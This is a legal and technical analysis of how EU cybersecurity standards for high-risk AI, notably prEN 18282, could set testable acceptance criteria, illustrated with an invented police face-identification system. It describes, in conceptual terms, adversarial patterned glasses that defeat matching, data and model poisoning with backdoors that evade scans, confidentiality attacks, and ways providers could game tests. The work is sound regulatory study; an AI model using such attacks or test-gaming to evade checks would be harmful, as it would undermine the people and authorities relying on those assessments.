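A checkable definition of a model flaw would need to state a property the model should have, because a tester cannot identify a defect without knowing what correct behaviour is. For the face-identification system, one such property is that photographs of different people give dissimilar lists of numbers. Suppose the model gives nearly the same list for every very dark photograph. Anyone who shades their face might then match a watchlist entry that came from a dark picture. An attacker who discovers this defect can send the police after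 the wrong person, even though nobody has tampered with the model.

A tester could check for this defect by submitting dark photographs of 1,000 different people and counting how many pairs the system wrongly treats as the same person. The definition would also need to set a limit on that count and require a link to possible harm, so that trivial defects do not qualify. The definition could limit "flaw" to defects that appear on ordinary inputs, without an attack, to reduce the overlap with adversarial examples. The provider would then test the dark photographs under clause 11.7 and the patterned glasses under clause 11.5.

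Such a definition would miss defects in properties that nobody thought to list. The standard could require some properties for every system and have providers add others for their own product, but passing the tests would be evidence only about the listed properties.

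## How test results become a pass or a fail

A test of an AI system produces a number, such as how many people wearing patterned glasses a face recognition system failed to match. An acceptance criterion is the rule that turns this number into a pass or a fail. Two competent assessors will reliably agree on the same system only if the rule also specifies how they attack it, how much effort they spend and how they count the results. prEN 18282 is supposed to contain objective criteria, but only buyers can read its clause on acceptance. The procedures already agreed for biometric testing show how much detail such a rule needs.

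### Why two assessors can disagree

The invented standard described earlier requires 200 trials with people in patterned glasses and allows at most 20 escapes. If the system's true escape rate is exactly 10 per cent, a laboratory that runs the trials correctly would pass it about 56 per cent of the time, because the number of escapes varies by chance. Two such laboratories would disagree in about half of all cases.

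Laboratories would almost always agree on systems further from the limit. A system with a true escape rate of 6 per cent would pass about 99 times in 100, and one with a rate of 15 per cent about 3 times in 100. The standard can also specify whether an uncertain result counts as a pass or a fail. If it required 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below 10 per cent, a laboratory could accept at most 12 escapes in 200, and the borderline system would nearly always fail.

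Differences in method are harder to deal with. One laboratory might compute its patterns with the newest published attack and the other with one from 2020. Both would report correct results, but those results would measure resistance to different attackers. *Assessing High-Risk Systems* (2025) similarly argues that the Act's term "sufficient robustness" has to be interpreted for a specific use, and that resistance to attacks needs different tests from stability under changing data.

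### What 300 trials without a failure prove

Suppose nobody escapes a match in 300 random trials. If the true escape rate were 1 per cent, the probability of this result would be:

(1 − 0.01)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

If the true escape rate were 1 per cent, the chance of seeing no escapes in 300 trials would be just under 5 per cent, and any higher rate would make that result even less likely. A laboratory that sees no escapes can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1 per cent. When there are no escapes, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. A single escape in 300 trials would raise it to about 1.6 per cent.

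The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that the laboratory drew them at random from the situations it wants to describe. Fifty trials with each of six volunteers would not be independent, because the same person in the same glasses tends to get the same result every time.

Random trials estimate a system's average failure rate, but an attacker breaks the assumption of randomness by looking for the worst case. Suppose one in every million possible patterns defeats the system. A test of 300 random patterns has a 0.03 per cent chance of including one, so the laboratory would almost certainly report no failures. But somebody with a copy of the model can compute a pattern that works and wear it every day, and the system will then fail nearly every time against this person.

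Running 300 trials with a real attack is better, but the 1 per cent limit then applies only to that attack. To extend it to attackers in general, the laboratory would need a random sample of the methods they will use, including methods nobody has invented yet. A certified defence avoids this problem, but only for changes within its certified radius.

### Three forms of acceptance criterion

A standard can set the limit itself, let the provider set and justify one, or require a process and check the records.

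| Form | Example | Main strength | How a provider could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical threshold in the standard | At most 20 escapes in 200 trials | Assessors can compare systems and usually agree | Optimise for the known test, or repeat it until the system passes |
| Threshold set and justified by the provider | The provider derives a limit from the harm a missed match could do | The limit can fit the system's purpose | Choose the limit after seeing the results |
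| Required process with records | A separate team attacks every new version, and the provider records what it did about each finding | It works where nobody has a good metric | Keep perfect records of weak attacks |

A company can improve a system's chance of passing by repeating the test and reporting only the best result. A system with a true escape rate of 12 per cent would pass the 20-in-200 test about 23 per cent of the time in one run. If the company could run the test up to three times, the system would pass more than half the time. The standard could prevent this by making the company register each test in advance and report every run.

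The company could also lower the similarity score needed for a match. People in patterned glasses would then escape less often, but the system would wrongly match more people to the watchlist. A limit on escapes therefore needs a limit on false matches at the same settings.

When the provider sets the limit, assessors can agree that 12 escapes are fewer than 20 but may disagree about whether 20 was a reasonable limit for a police tool. A provider that fixes the limit before the tests can't fit it to the results, but can still choose a lenient one.

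A required process suits attacks such as prompt injection, which have no natural measure of size. It also makes the provider keep testing as attacks improve. But two assessors could agree that the records are complete even though any skilled attacker could defeat the system. I would always require a process, and add a threshold wherever a usable metric exists.

### What the Spanish supervisor advises

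Spain's AI supervisor (AESIA, 2025) has written a non-binding cybersecurity guide for providers and deployers to use until harmonised standards are available. The guide grew out of a Spanish pilot in which companies worked with authorities on complying with the Act.

The guide mainly recommends a process. The provider lists the system's assets and everyone who has access to them, identifies each asset's vulnerabilities, assigns security controls and regularly reviews whether they work. One team develops the model and another attacks it. The provider also sets a minimum frequency for security audits and documents the parameters it uses to measure cybersecurity.

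AESIA's guide asks for indicators with "clearly defined thresholds", which should warn the deployer when the system behaves abnormally, but the provider has to choose the values. These thresholds are mainly for monitoring a system in use, not for deciding whether it is good enough to sell.

One of the guide's two running examples, a biometric system that records employees' attendance, resembles the face-identification system. The provider recognises that somebody could wear a T-shirt with an adversarial pattern that makes the system mistake them for a colleague or fail to find them in its database. It responds with two named defensive techniques and regular penetration tests, in which testers try to break in as an attacker would. The example includes quarterly internal reviews and an annual external audit, but it sets no limit on how many T-shirt attacks may succeed, so two assessors could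 check that the tests took place but would have no common rule for judging the results.

Lists of recommended controls can also include weak ones. The guide suggests defensive distillation to resist evasion attacks, but Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated this training method in 2016 with attacks that succeeded every time. A provider could adopt it, document it correctly and gain very little protection. The guide does state that its lists are incomplete and that providers should follow new research.

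AESIA takes the broad view of who counts as an attacker. It says that "users, legitimate or not" may carry out third-party attacks, so a provider following the guide would test for attacks by a police officer with a valid login.

### Objective criteria and clause 11.9

The commitment to "objective criteria" in the scope of prEN 18282 dates from the original proposal, which BSI, the British standards body, published as *Cybersecurity specifications for AI systems*. The proposal contains the same sentence and is based on the AI Act's text of March 2024. The drafters therefore did not add the commitment in response to the Commission's criticism of 2025.

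Clause 11.9, "Acceptance criteria", is the obvious place to fulfil it. The contents list of CEN-CENELEC's draft shows this clause starting on the same page as clauses 11.7, 11.8 and 12, so it can hardly be longer than a few paragraphs, which is too short to set numerical limits for every attack on every kind of high-risk system. It probably describes how providers should set their own limits, although it could also refer to criteria elsewhere in the draft.

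The public parts of the draft leave several questions open:

- Does the provider have to fix its limits before testing?
- Does one successful attack mean a fail, or is some rate of success acceptable?
- How many trials and how much confidence does a pass require?
- Who decides whether a limit set by the provider is strict enough?

A criterion can be objective without being demanding. "The provider has documented a threshold and met it" is easy to check, and two assessors would nearly always agree on it, but a provider could satisfy it by setting the threshold at 150 escapes in 200.

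Assessors could also disagree about whether a provider's justified alternative to a technique is good enough. However, the draft's third principle mentions only alternative measures, not alternative acceptance criteria, so on a strict reading a provider could replace a defence but would still have to pass the same test.

### How laboratories test biometric products

The biometrics field has agreed on procedures for two kinds of attack. In a presentation attack, the attacker shows the camera something fake, such as a printed photograph or a mask. In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds forged images directly into the software.

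ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing whether products detect presentation attacks, uses two main error rates. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the product accepts as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine users it rejects as attackers. A product that rejected everybody would have an APCER of zero, so a laboratory has to report both rates. The laboratory calculates APCER separately for each type of fake, so good results against paper masks can't offset poor ones against silicone masks.

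ISO/IEC 30107-3 also defines a metric for people trying to avoid recognition, such as a wanted person wearing patterned glasses. It is the share of their attempts in which an identification system fails to return their identity. The standard sets no pass mark for any of these metrics.

CEN supplies pass marks in a separate series of technical specifications, CEN/TS 18212. Under its third part, CEN's *Personal identification* (2026), each type of product and use has an "application profile" that specifies the tests and the limits. The final draft of this part distinguishes basic, substantial and high levels of assurance. At the high level, one successful attack is enough to fail the product, unless the attack took more effort than the evaluation covers. (In these attack tests, confusingly, "PASS" means that the attack succeeded.)

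CEN's *Personal identification — European requirements for biometric products — Part 5* (2024), a working draft on faces, includes a profile for remote identity checks. It requires at least 60 trials with videos, ten for each of six people the attackers impersonate, and none may succeed. After each failed trial, the attacker works out what went wrong and changes the next attempt, so the procedure somewhat resembles an adaptive attack.

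If the 60 trials were random and independent, no successful attacks would put the success rate below about 5 per cent. The trials are neither random nor independent, so the result mainly shows that these testers failed with these videos. Another test in the profile uses only 20 trials, in which two people try to pass as somebody they resemble. A commenter asked what this test could add when the profile already requires a false-match rate of at most one in a million. The drafters answered that the required rate applies to the algorithm, while the 20 trials check the whole product, whose manufacturer may have relaxed the match threshold for convenience.

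Under the draft, assessors also score the effort behind each attack. They give points for time, expertise, knowledge of the product, equipment and access, first for developing the attack and then for carrying it out. A home-made paper mask scores 5, which is too low for a rating. A video shown on a large television and responding correctly to a check for a living person scores 15, or "Basic", and a detailed three-dimensional mask scores 21, or "Enhanced Basic". The draft mistakenly rates a make-up attack with 20 points as "Enhanced Basic", although that band starts at 21.

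The face draft requires injection tests to cover at least ten types of attack and two ways of injecting them. It takes the rules for passing and the method of scoring effort from a separate CEN document, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), later published as CEN/TS 18099. Here too, no injection may succeed unless the profile states otherwise for a particular test. ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025) is an early draft of an international standard on the same subject.

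The published face specification, also titled *Personal identification* (2026), has been valid since July 2026, and its numbers may differ from those in the working draft. The Estonian standards catalogue does not link it to any EU directive or regulation, so following it gives no presumption of conformity. It is still only a technical specification, but work on turning it into a full European standard began on 31 August 2026, according to DIN's *Personal identification* page.

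The face-identification company could use the method but probably not a ready-made profile. The working draft's first five profiles include remote identity checks, digital identity wallets and automated border gates, but none covers searching recorded footage. The draft's tests also concentrate on impersonation, whereas a wanted person would mostly try to avoid a match. The third part allows tests of such concealment, so a profile for police watchlists would fit into the series.

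### What international AI standards supply

ISO/IEC 27090, which covers security threats to AI systems, was still a draft when CEN-CENELEC cited it in May 2026. Its full title describes it as guidance, so it can help a provider identify threats and choose controls, but it does not give an assessor a pass mark.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys ways to assess it. Part 2, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods, which prove mathematically that a network's output stays within certain bounds for a whole range of inputs. A third part, on statistical methods, was in preparation in 2025. An assessor can use Part 2 to check whether a proof is sound. The series provides vocabulary and methods for an acceptance criterion, but the user still has to choose the range of inputs and set the limit for what counts as robust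 enough.

### A complete claim for the face-identification system

The company could combine these elements in a claim that another laboratory can repeat. All the figures below are invented.

| Element | Content of the claim |
|---|---|
| System | Version 4.1, with the match threshold and camera settings that the police will use |
| Attacker's aim | A person on the watchlist tries to avoid a match |
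| Attacker's knowledge | A full copy of the model, including its parameters |
| Permitted change | A printed pattern on the frame of a pair of glasses, with the face still recognisable to a careful person |
| Attack effort | Two experts, 20 days to develop the attack, ordinary computers and a colour printer |
| Trials | 300 volunteers on a test watchlist, each passing the camera once in glasses designed for them |
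| Metrics | Share of volunteers who escape a match, and number of false matches among 10,000 strangers at the same settings |
| Thresholds, fixed on 1 September 2027 | 95 per cent confidence that the escape rate is below 10 per cent, and at most 10 false matches |
| Result on 15 October 2027 | 18 escapes (6 per cent, with an upper limit of about 9 per cent) and 7 false matches, so the system passes |
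| Validity | Attack methods published by 1 September 2027, with new tests after 12 months or any change to the model |

The claim covers only attackers like the one it describes, so it does not cover somebody who wants a stranger to match the watchlist, or a pattern painted on the face. The confidence limit likewise applies only to the attack these two experts developed, and a better team might have developed a much more damaging one.

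Two laboratories could now agree on whether the system meets its threshold, but they might still disagree about whether the threshold is acceptable. The company accepts an escape rate below 10 per cent. Under the biometric rule for high assurance, any one of the 18 escapes would fail the system if the attack was within the level of effort the evaluation covers.

Assessors could still disagree about how to apply that proviso. On the 2024 scale, one assessor might give the attack 6 points for 20 days of development, 5 for expertise, 6 for knowledge of secret parameters and 3 for taking up to a day to carry out. The total is 20, the top of the Basic band. A second assessor might count the computers as specialised equipment and add 2 points, which moves the attack into Enhanced Basic. If the evaluation covered only Basic attacks, the first assessor would fail the system and the second would disregard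 all 18 escapes. A standard that uses such a scale would need worked examples for AI attacks, including examples of which computers count as ordinary.

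## Other legal routes: product security law, certificates and common specifications

A provider could satisfy Article 15's cybersecurity duty without prEN 18282 by complying with the Cyber Resilience Act (the EU law on the security of products with digital elements), obtaining a certificate under the Cybersecurity Act of 2019, or following common specifications that the Commission would write. For now, none of these routes removes the need to show that a system resists attacks. The Cyber Resilience Act route requires much the same evidence, no certification scheme appears to cover attacks on AI, and the Commission does not appear to have proposed common specifications for Article 15.

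### The conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers commercial hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. The invented face-identification system qualifies because it receives footage from cameras and compares it with a police database. The Act excludes medical devices, motor vehicles and products developed only for national security or defence, so their providers cannot use this route.

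Article 12, in the text on EUR-Lex, treats a high-risk AI system as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements on three conditions:

- The product fulfils the general security requirements in Part I of Annex I.
- The manufacturer's processes comply with Part II of Annex I, on finding and fixing vulnerabilities.
- The manufacturer's EU declaration of conformity demonstrates "the achievement of the level of cybersecurity protection required under Article 15".

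The effect of Article 12 depends mostly on the last condition. A declaration of conformity is a short document in which the manufacturer takes responsibility for its product. It identifies the product and lists the standards or certificates used, but has no section for test results. On a lenient reading, the manufacturer could meet the condition by adding a sentence stating that its system reaches the level Article 15 requires. A strict reading would also require evidence in the technical documentation, which includes a risk assessment and test reports.

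The strict reading is more convincing, because the condition would achieve almost nothing if a bare statement were enough and because, under recital 51, the risk assessment should consider "AI specific vulnerabilities such as data poisoning or adversarial attacks". But the strict reading makes the route nearly circular, since the company has to demonstrate Article 15's level of protection to be treated as having reached it. The main benefit is less paperwork, because one risk assessment can serve both laws.

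The Digital Omnibus left these conditions unchanged. It added a paragraph to the AI Act under which systems that meet them "shall be deemed to comply" with Article 15's cybersecurity requirements (reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 42* page). According to Recital 19 of the Omnibus, the aim was to make the existing rule more visible. The paragraph has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement*.

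"Deemed" sounds stronger than "presumed", the word the AI Act uses for standards and certificates, so a provider might argue that an authority cannot rebut deemed compliance. The difference is probably small in practice, because an authority with evidence that patterned glasses defeat the system could argue that the company never demonstrated the required level of cybersecurity and so did not meet the conditions.

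### Whether general product security covers attacks on AI

Annex I of the Cyber Resilience Act does not mention AI, models or training data. Its first requirement, an appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks, is broad enough to cover all four attacks. The more specific requirements fit some of the attacks much better than others.

The confidentiality requirement in Annex I is the best match. It covers data that a product stores, transmits or otherwise processes, which clearly includes the watchlist. Under the definition of a confidentiality attack in prEN 18282, it is less certain that the watchlist is covered. Annex I gives encryption as an example, which would not stop a contractor with a login from reading similarity scores, but it also mentions other technical means, which could include hiding the scores. A separate requirement to record access to data could help the police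 notice somebody who submits hundreds of photographs.

For data poisoning, the closest requirement is to protect data and programs against changes the user has not authorised. This would cover an intruder who edits the watchlist after the police have installed the system. It fits the 100 doctored photographs poorly, because they entered the training data before the product had any users.

Manufacturers have two duties that can help against model poisoning. They must exercise due diligence when they integrate third-party components, and they must keep a software bill of materials, a record of the components in their software. The due diligence duty helps even when the supplier of an open-source component has no duty to cooperate under the AI Act, because it falls on the manufacturer. The bill of materials may help less, because the law defines software as computer code and a pre-trained component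 consists largely of numbers. A manufacturer could therefore argue that the parameters do not belong in the record.

Adversarial examples create a different problem, because the wording may be too strict. Products must come to market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". The law defines a vulnerability as any weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, and treats it as exploitable if an adversary could use it effectively under practical conditions. Glasses that fool the model on an ordinary street would meet that test, but an attack that changes individual pixels might not if nobody can access the images between the camera and the model.

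Read literally, this requirement could keep nearly every face-identification system off the market, since no known defence stops all such attacks. But it applies only "where applicable" and on the basis of the risk assessment, which gives the manufacturer some discretion. Recital 55 adds that a manufacturer who finds a requirement inapplicable should deal with the risk in another way, for instance by limiting the product to trusted environments or informing users. A system for finding wanted people in public places cannot be limited to trusted environments, so the company would mostly have to warn the police, which would not make the glasses any less effective.

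The Cyber Resilience Act has stronger rules for products after they are sold. Manufacturers must test their products regularly and fix vulnerabilities "without delay" throughout a support period. Under the AI Act's internal control procedure, by contrast, a newly published attack does not trigger a new assessment. If somebody published a pattern that defeated the face-identification system, the company would have to respond under the Cyber Resilience Act. Faulty code can usually be fixed with a small update, but the company might have to retrain the model, and a slightly different pattern could defeat the new version.

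The two laws also protect different people. The risk assessment under the Cyber Resilience Act must consider the health and safety of users, which includes a police officer using the system but not an innocent person whom it matches to the watchlist. For high-risk AI, Recital 51 of the same Act adds risks to fundamental rights "as relevant", though recitals are not strictly binding.

Standards for the Cyber Resilience Act are unlikely to supply the missing tests soon. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) describes a standard dated 18 November that sets generic principles for managing a product's security from design to decommissioning. More than 30 standards are in preparation, and the Commission gives door locks, routers, browsers and password managers as examples of the products they cover.

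Once the Commission cites such standards, products that meet them will be presumed to conform with the Cyber Resilience Act requirements the standards cover. A face-identification company might then satisfy the first two conditions of that Act's Article 12 without testing its system against glasses designed to fool it. This is another reason for a strict reading of the condition on the level of cybersecurity that Article 15 of the AI Act requires.

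### What a cybersecurity certificate would have to cover

Under Article 42(2) of the AI Act, a high-risk AI system is presumed to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it has a certificate or statement of conformity under an EU cybersecurity scheme whose reference has been published in the Official Journal. The presumption applies only to the requirements that the certificate or statement covers. Certificates are issued by an independent body. A company can issue a statement of conformity itself, but the Cybersecurity Act allows this only for low-risk products.

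The EUCC, the EU scheme for hardware and software products, uses an international evaluation method called Common Criteria. Evaluators compare a product with its security target, a document that lists the threats the product should resist and the functions that protect it. A certificate therefore provides no evidence about threats the security target leaves out. Manufacturers already use various forms of certification for products such as smartcards and smart meter gateways.

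Suppose the face-identification company keeps the watchlist's encryption keys in a certified hardware device. The certificate is good evidence that the keys are safe, but it gives the AI system no presumption of conformity, because Article 42(2) requires a certificate for the system itself. Even a certificate for the whole system would not show that it resists attacks using patterned glasses if the certificate's security target covered only logins and encryption.

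In principle, the company could include attacks with patterned glasses in a security target. Common Criteria evaluators already rate attacks by the time, expertise and equipment required, much like the scale in CEN's draft on face recognition. But the evaluators would also need an agreed way to attack a model and to decide how many successful attacks are acceptable, which an evaluation scheme that covers software does not necessarily provide.

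As of early December 2026, there appears to be no EU certification scheme for AI-specific attacks. The *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) promises more capacity to evaluate AI models and a secure testing platform for critical sectors, including public administration, but the European Commission's summary of the plan does not mention a certification scheme. A good result on the platform could be useful evidence, but it would not give a presumption of conformity under Article 42(2), because it is neither a certificate nor a statement of conformity.

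Because the two laws define cybersecurity differently, a mismatch that Nolte and colleagues criticise, a provider whose certificate covers power failures might claim that it also counts towards robustness. The Cyber Resilience Act uses the Cybersecurity Act's definition but avoids this dispute, because its Article 12 expressly leaves the AI Act's accuracy and robustness requirements unaffected. Article 42(2) of the AI Act contains no such reservation, although it refers only to "cybersecurity requirements".

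### What the Cybersecurity Act 2 proposal might change

On 21 January 2026, the Commission proposed a Cybersecurity Act 2 to revise the 2019 law. For AI, the most relevant question is who would write the technical content of certification schemes. In response, CEN and CENELEC asked the Commission to keep European standards as the "backbone" of these schemes. They want technical specifications from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to remain a last resort.

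CADE's *European standards bodies push to keep cybersecurity certification tied to EU standards* describes a broader conflict between EU institutions that want faster, more flexible rules and standards bodies that want to keep the consensus process. If ENISA had more freedom to write specifications, it could develop tests for a certification scheme covering AI attacks without waiting for CEN and CENELEC. This might have been attractive in 2025, when the AI standards missed their deadlines. But ENISA would face the same scientific problems as the drafters of prEN 18282, probably with less input from companies and national experts.

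The proposal does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. A faster procedure would not remove the limit in Article 42(2), so a certificate would still count only for the attacks that its scheme evaluates.

### When the Commission can write common specifications

Before it can adopt common specifications, according to the European Commission's *Article 41* page, the Commission must have requested a standard, and at least one of these conditions must apply:

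- No European standards body accepted the request.
- The standards bodies did not deliver on time.
- The standards "insufficiently address fundamental rights concerns".
- The standards do not comply with the request.

Another condition is that the Commission has not published a reference to a standard that covers the requirements and "no such reference is expected to be published within a reasonable period".

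CEN and CENELEC missed two deadlines, so the condition on late delivery is probably met, unless the Commission's new request of 2025 gave them more time. The additional condition is harder to meet while the cybersecurity standard is planned for publication in January 2027. If the national bodies rejected the draft, that condition would be easier to meet, but the Commission would have less than a year to write its own rules before December 2027.

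The citation of the quality management standard, which Ingenieros.es reported in October, should not prevent common specifications on cybersecurity, because Article 41 refers to the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, which do not include quality management. If the risk management standard were cited, a literal reading of Article 41 might rule out common specifications for every requirement in that group. The better reading takes each requirement separately, because the same article requires the Commission to repeal only those parts of its specifications that cover "the same requirements" as a newly cited standard.

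Article 41 is of little use against a weak standard that the Commission has already cited. The Commission would first have to withdraw the citation. It would also have to show that the standard neglects fundamental rights or departs from the Commission's request, because technical weakness is not one of the listed conditions. A standard that let most wearers of patterned glasses escape a match might meet either condition.

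The Commission must also consult an advisory forum and use the examination procedure, as it does when it withdraws a citation. Systems that follow the specifications are presumed to meet the Act's requirements only as far as the specifications cover them. A provider may use a different method, but must justify that it protects "to a level at least equivalent" to the specifications. This is stricter than the rule for standards, under which a provider using its own method only has to show that its system meets the Act.

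*EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that in October 2025 the Commission was not considering common specifications. Officials told EU lawmakers that they lacked the time and resources. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* later described a plan to issue non-binding guidelines instead if standards were still unavailable. Guidelines could help a provider understand its duties, but they give no presumption of conformity.

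The Digital Omnibus has since given the Commission 16 more months for Annex III systems, which weakens the argument about time. The lack of resources may be the bigger obstacle, because officials would have to settle the questions about attack methods and acceptable failure rates that JTC 21 has spent years discussing.

### The three routes for the face-identification company

| Route | What is checked | Who checks it | Which attacks it covers |
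|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 12 | General product security, and evidence that the system reaches Article 15's level | The market surveillance authority, before sale | All four if the company's evidence covers them; recital 51 names only data poisoning and adversarial attacks |
| Certificate under the Cybersecurity Act | The claims that the scheme evaluates | A certification body, then the market surveillance authority for the other requirements | None under any known scheme |
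| Common specifications | The Commission's technical rules | The company itself if standards or specifications cover all the other requirements too; otherwise the market surveillance authority | Possibly all four, but no specifications exist |

The market surveillance authority appears in every row because the customer is a police force. Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act generally leaves the choice of assessment procedure to the AI Act, which lets a biometrics provider assess itself only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Complying with the Cyber Resilience Act or holding a certificate does not meet that condition. The company could therefore benefit from either route on cybersecurity and still need an outside assessment.

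The Cyber Resilience Act can require an outside assessor for some other systems. It lists "important" products, such as network management systems, that may need a stricter check. If such a product is also a high-risk AI system that the provider could otherwise self-assess, the Cyber Resilience Act's procedure applies to its general security requirements. An AI system that manages a telecommunications network could be one example. The list also includes biometric readers, but only as part of identity and access management, so it probably does not cover a system that searches recorded footage.

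The AI Act's duties for Annex III systems begin on 2 December 2027, nine days before the Cyber Resilience Act's main requirements apply on 11 December. A company that first sells its system between those dates may be unable to use Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, because it would need a declaration of conformity under a law whose product requirements do not apply yet.

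## How far a presumption of conformity would be justified

An authority could presume three different things about a provider that follows a cited cybersecurity standard:

- The system is resilient to attacks.
- The system withstood stated attacks, under a stated threat model, on a stated date.
- The provider identified, treated, tested and documented the risks with due care.

Article 15(5) begins by requiring a resilient system, so presuming conformity with the whole paragraph would mean presuming that the system is resilient. Research justifies that only within narrow limits, mainly for the privacy of training data. For most attacks, the evidence can justify a presumption about test results and due care.

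### What the evidence supports for each attack

| Attack | The system is resilient | The system withstood stated attacks on a stated date | The provider took due care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Only against a limited number of changed training examples, usually with a loss of accuracy | Yes for the training process, if the provider poisons copies of its own data; no for the model on sale | Yes, with records of who supplied and edited the data |
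| Model poisoning | No, because some backdoors escape every efficient test | Only that a named scanner found no backdoor of the kinds it can detect | Yes, if the supplier documents how it trained the component |
| Adversarial examples | Only for changes much smaller than patterned glasses, and not for prompt injection | Yes, if the testers adapted their attacks to the system's defences | Yes, but good records cannot make up for weak attacks |
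| Confidentiality attacks | Yes for people in the training data, up to a stated privacy limit; no for the watchlist or the model itself | Yes, with a separate test for each kind of attack | Yes, with records of what each user can see and how often they can query the system |

The table leaves out model flaws, because nobody can test for them until a standard defines them.

Differential privacy comes closest to justifying a presumption of resilience, because it limits what a model can reveal about any one person, whatever the attack. A standard could set that limit and require an audit of the training code. An authority could then reasonably presume that the face-identification company's system protects the people in the company's own 1,000,000 training images.

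A presumption of conformity would be least justified for model poisoning. A clean scan is weak evidence that a component has not been poisoned, so an authority could presume little more than that the company chose its supplier carefully and checked what it received. Even that presumption is doubtful if the supplier refuses to explain how it trained the component.

The choice of claim matters most when someone discovers a new attack. Suppose the company sells its system in January 2028, and in June a university publishes a better way to design patterned glasses. Under a presumption of resilience, the authority has to show that the new glasses defeat the system often enough to breach Article 15. Under a presumption about stated attacks, the new method falls outside the presumption, and the company has to show that its system copes or that the remaining risk is acceptable. Under a presumption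 of due care, the authority would look at how quickly the company noticed the publication and what it did next.

The wording of Article 15(5) allows such distinctions. Its third sentence requires measures against the named attacks, and a standard can describe measures well, but its first sentence requires a result, namely that the system is resilient. Annex ZA could list the third sentence as covered and the first as covered only for attacks that the provider has tested the system against.

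### The case for a broad presumption

The main argument for a broad presumption is legal certainty. For *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI applications. Companies were very unsure what evidence would demonstrate compliance, particularly on bias testing and the robustness of models. One manufacturer could document its development process clearly but did not know which methods of validating its systems' performance would be acceptable. (Kilian runs an AI testing company and sits on the board of the German AI Association, so he has a stake in the subject.) The European Commission also expects harmonised standards to give providers a clear path and reduce the risk of legal challenges.

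Legal certainty depends on how clear the presumption's limits are, and a narrow presumption can be clearer than a broad one. A company can plan around a presumption that covers six tested attacks until December 2028. If the presumption vaguely covers "cybersecurity", the company may discover its limits only in court. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) make a similar point about Annex ZA in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, a paper that strongly supports technical standards. They want the annex to match individual clauses of a standard to legal provisions, because a vague annex weakens the presumption and makes litigation more likely.

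Supporters of a broad presumption can also argue that careful work under a good standard is enough, because the Act requires only an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity. Nolte and colleagues infer from that word, probably correctly, that a provider may leave an acceptable residual risk, but somebody still has to judge whether the risk is acceptable. If 60 of 100 people in patterned glasses escape a match, excellent records do not make the system appropriate for finding dangerous people. A presumption of due care would leave that judgement to be made, whereas under a presumption of resilience the system would count as appropriate until an authority proved otherwise.

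Authorities can also rebut the presumption, so a mistake in the standard need not be permanent. Rebuttal works reasonably well for a fault in one product but less well for a fault in the standard, because most of the market is likely to follow the same text. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (Gornet and Maxwell, 2024) describes harmonised standards as practically obligatory for companies that want to stay competitive. Kilian and colleagues also warn of a "negative" presumption, in which authorities distrust providers that demonstrate compliance in some other way. If the standard omits an important attack, many products could have the same weakness, and authorities would have to deal with them one at a time.

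Other safety standards also rest on imperfect tests. Gornet and Maxwell note that product standards often set thresholds, for example for resistance to fire. A fire door passes after a test in one furnace, although real fires vary, and few people would call the resulting presumption unjustified. Burglary is a closer comparison to attacks on AI systems because burglars, unlike fires, can adapt to the test. European standards grade burglar-resistant doors by the tools used against them and the minutes they hold out. Each grade applies to a stated kind of attacker, so the comparison supports a presumption that a system resists the tested attacks better than it supports a presumption that the system is resilient in general.

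### The case against a broad presumption

Attackers can adapt to a published test. Nolte and colleagues make this point about defences in general, and the experiments with adaptive attacks on language models support it. The standard could address this by publishing the rules of the test without fixing the attack. It could require testers to study the system's defences and design an attack against them, which would leave a provider much less able to prepare for the test. This is a better solution than keeping the tests secret, which is unrealistic because the EU's highest court has found a public interest in access to cited standards.

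Standards also become outdated faster than committees revise them. Kilian and colleagues cite a median of 28.5 months from the Commission's request to a finished standard. If prEN 18282 appears in January 2027 as planned, it will have taken almost 44 months from the first request. Research moved on considerably in that time. For example, the experiments that undermined percentage limits on poisoned data date from 2025, after drafting had begun.

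This objection is strongest against a standard that lists attacks or fixes technical limits. A standard that sets a testing procedure lasts longer, because testers can follow the same rules with newer attacks. Bisconti and Galisai suggest a middle option, where providers use libraries of simulated threats and update them periodically.

Authorities may lack the means to rebut a presumption of conformity, and Gornet and Maxwell note that many AI systems will reach the market without an outside audit. They mention breast implants and glucose monitors that had serious defects despite carrying the CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU law. The implant scandal shows how long a defect can stay hidden when nobody repeats the tests, but it is an imperfect comparison because the manufacturer had secretly used industrial silicone, and no standard prevents fraud by itself.

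Standards could make evaluations easier to repeat. Bisconti and Galisai propose that providers supply a ready-made test environment in which third parties can easily rerun the evaluation. An authority could then try a newly published attack on digital images without building its own copy of the face-identification system, but it would still need volunteers and a camera to test attacks that involve wearing glasses.

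### Who decides which risks are acceptable

The longest-running objection concerns democratic control. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) predicted that the "real rule-making" would occur in standardisation. They argued that even technical safety standards contain value judgements, such as how much risk is acceptable, and that the European Parliament has no binding veto over a standard. They also saw a constitutional problem, because case law dating from 1958 bars the EU from handing broad discretionary powers to private bodies, and letting a standard balance fundamental rights comes close to doing so. The CJEU has not yet resolved this problem for the AI Act.

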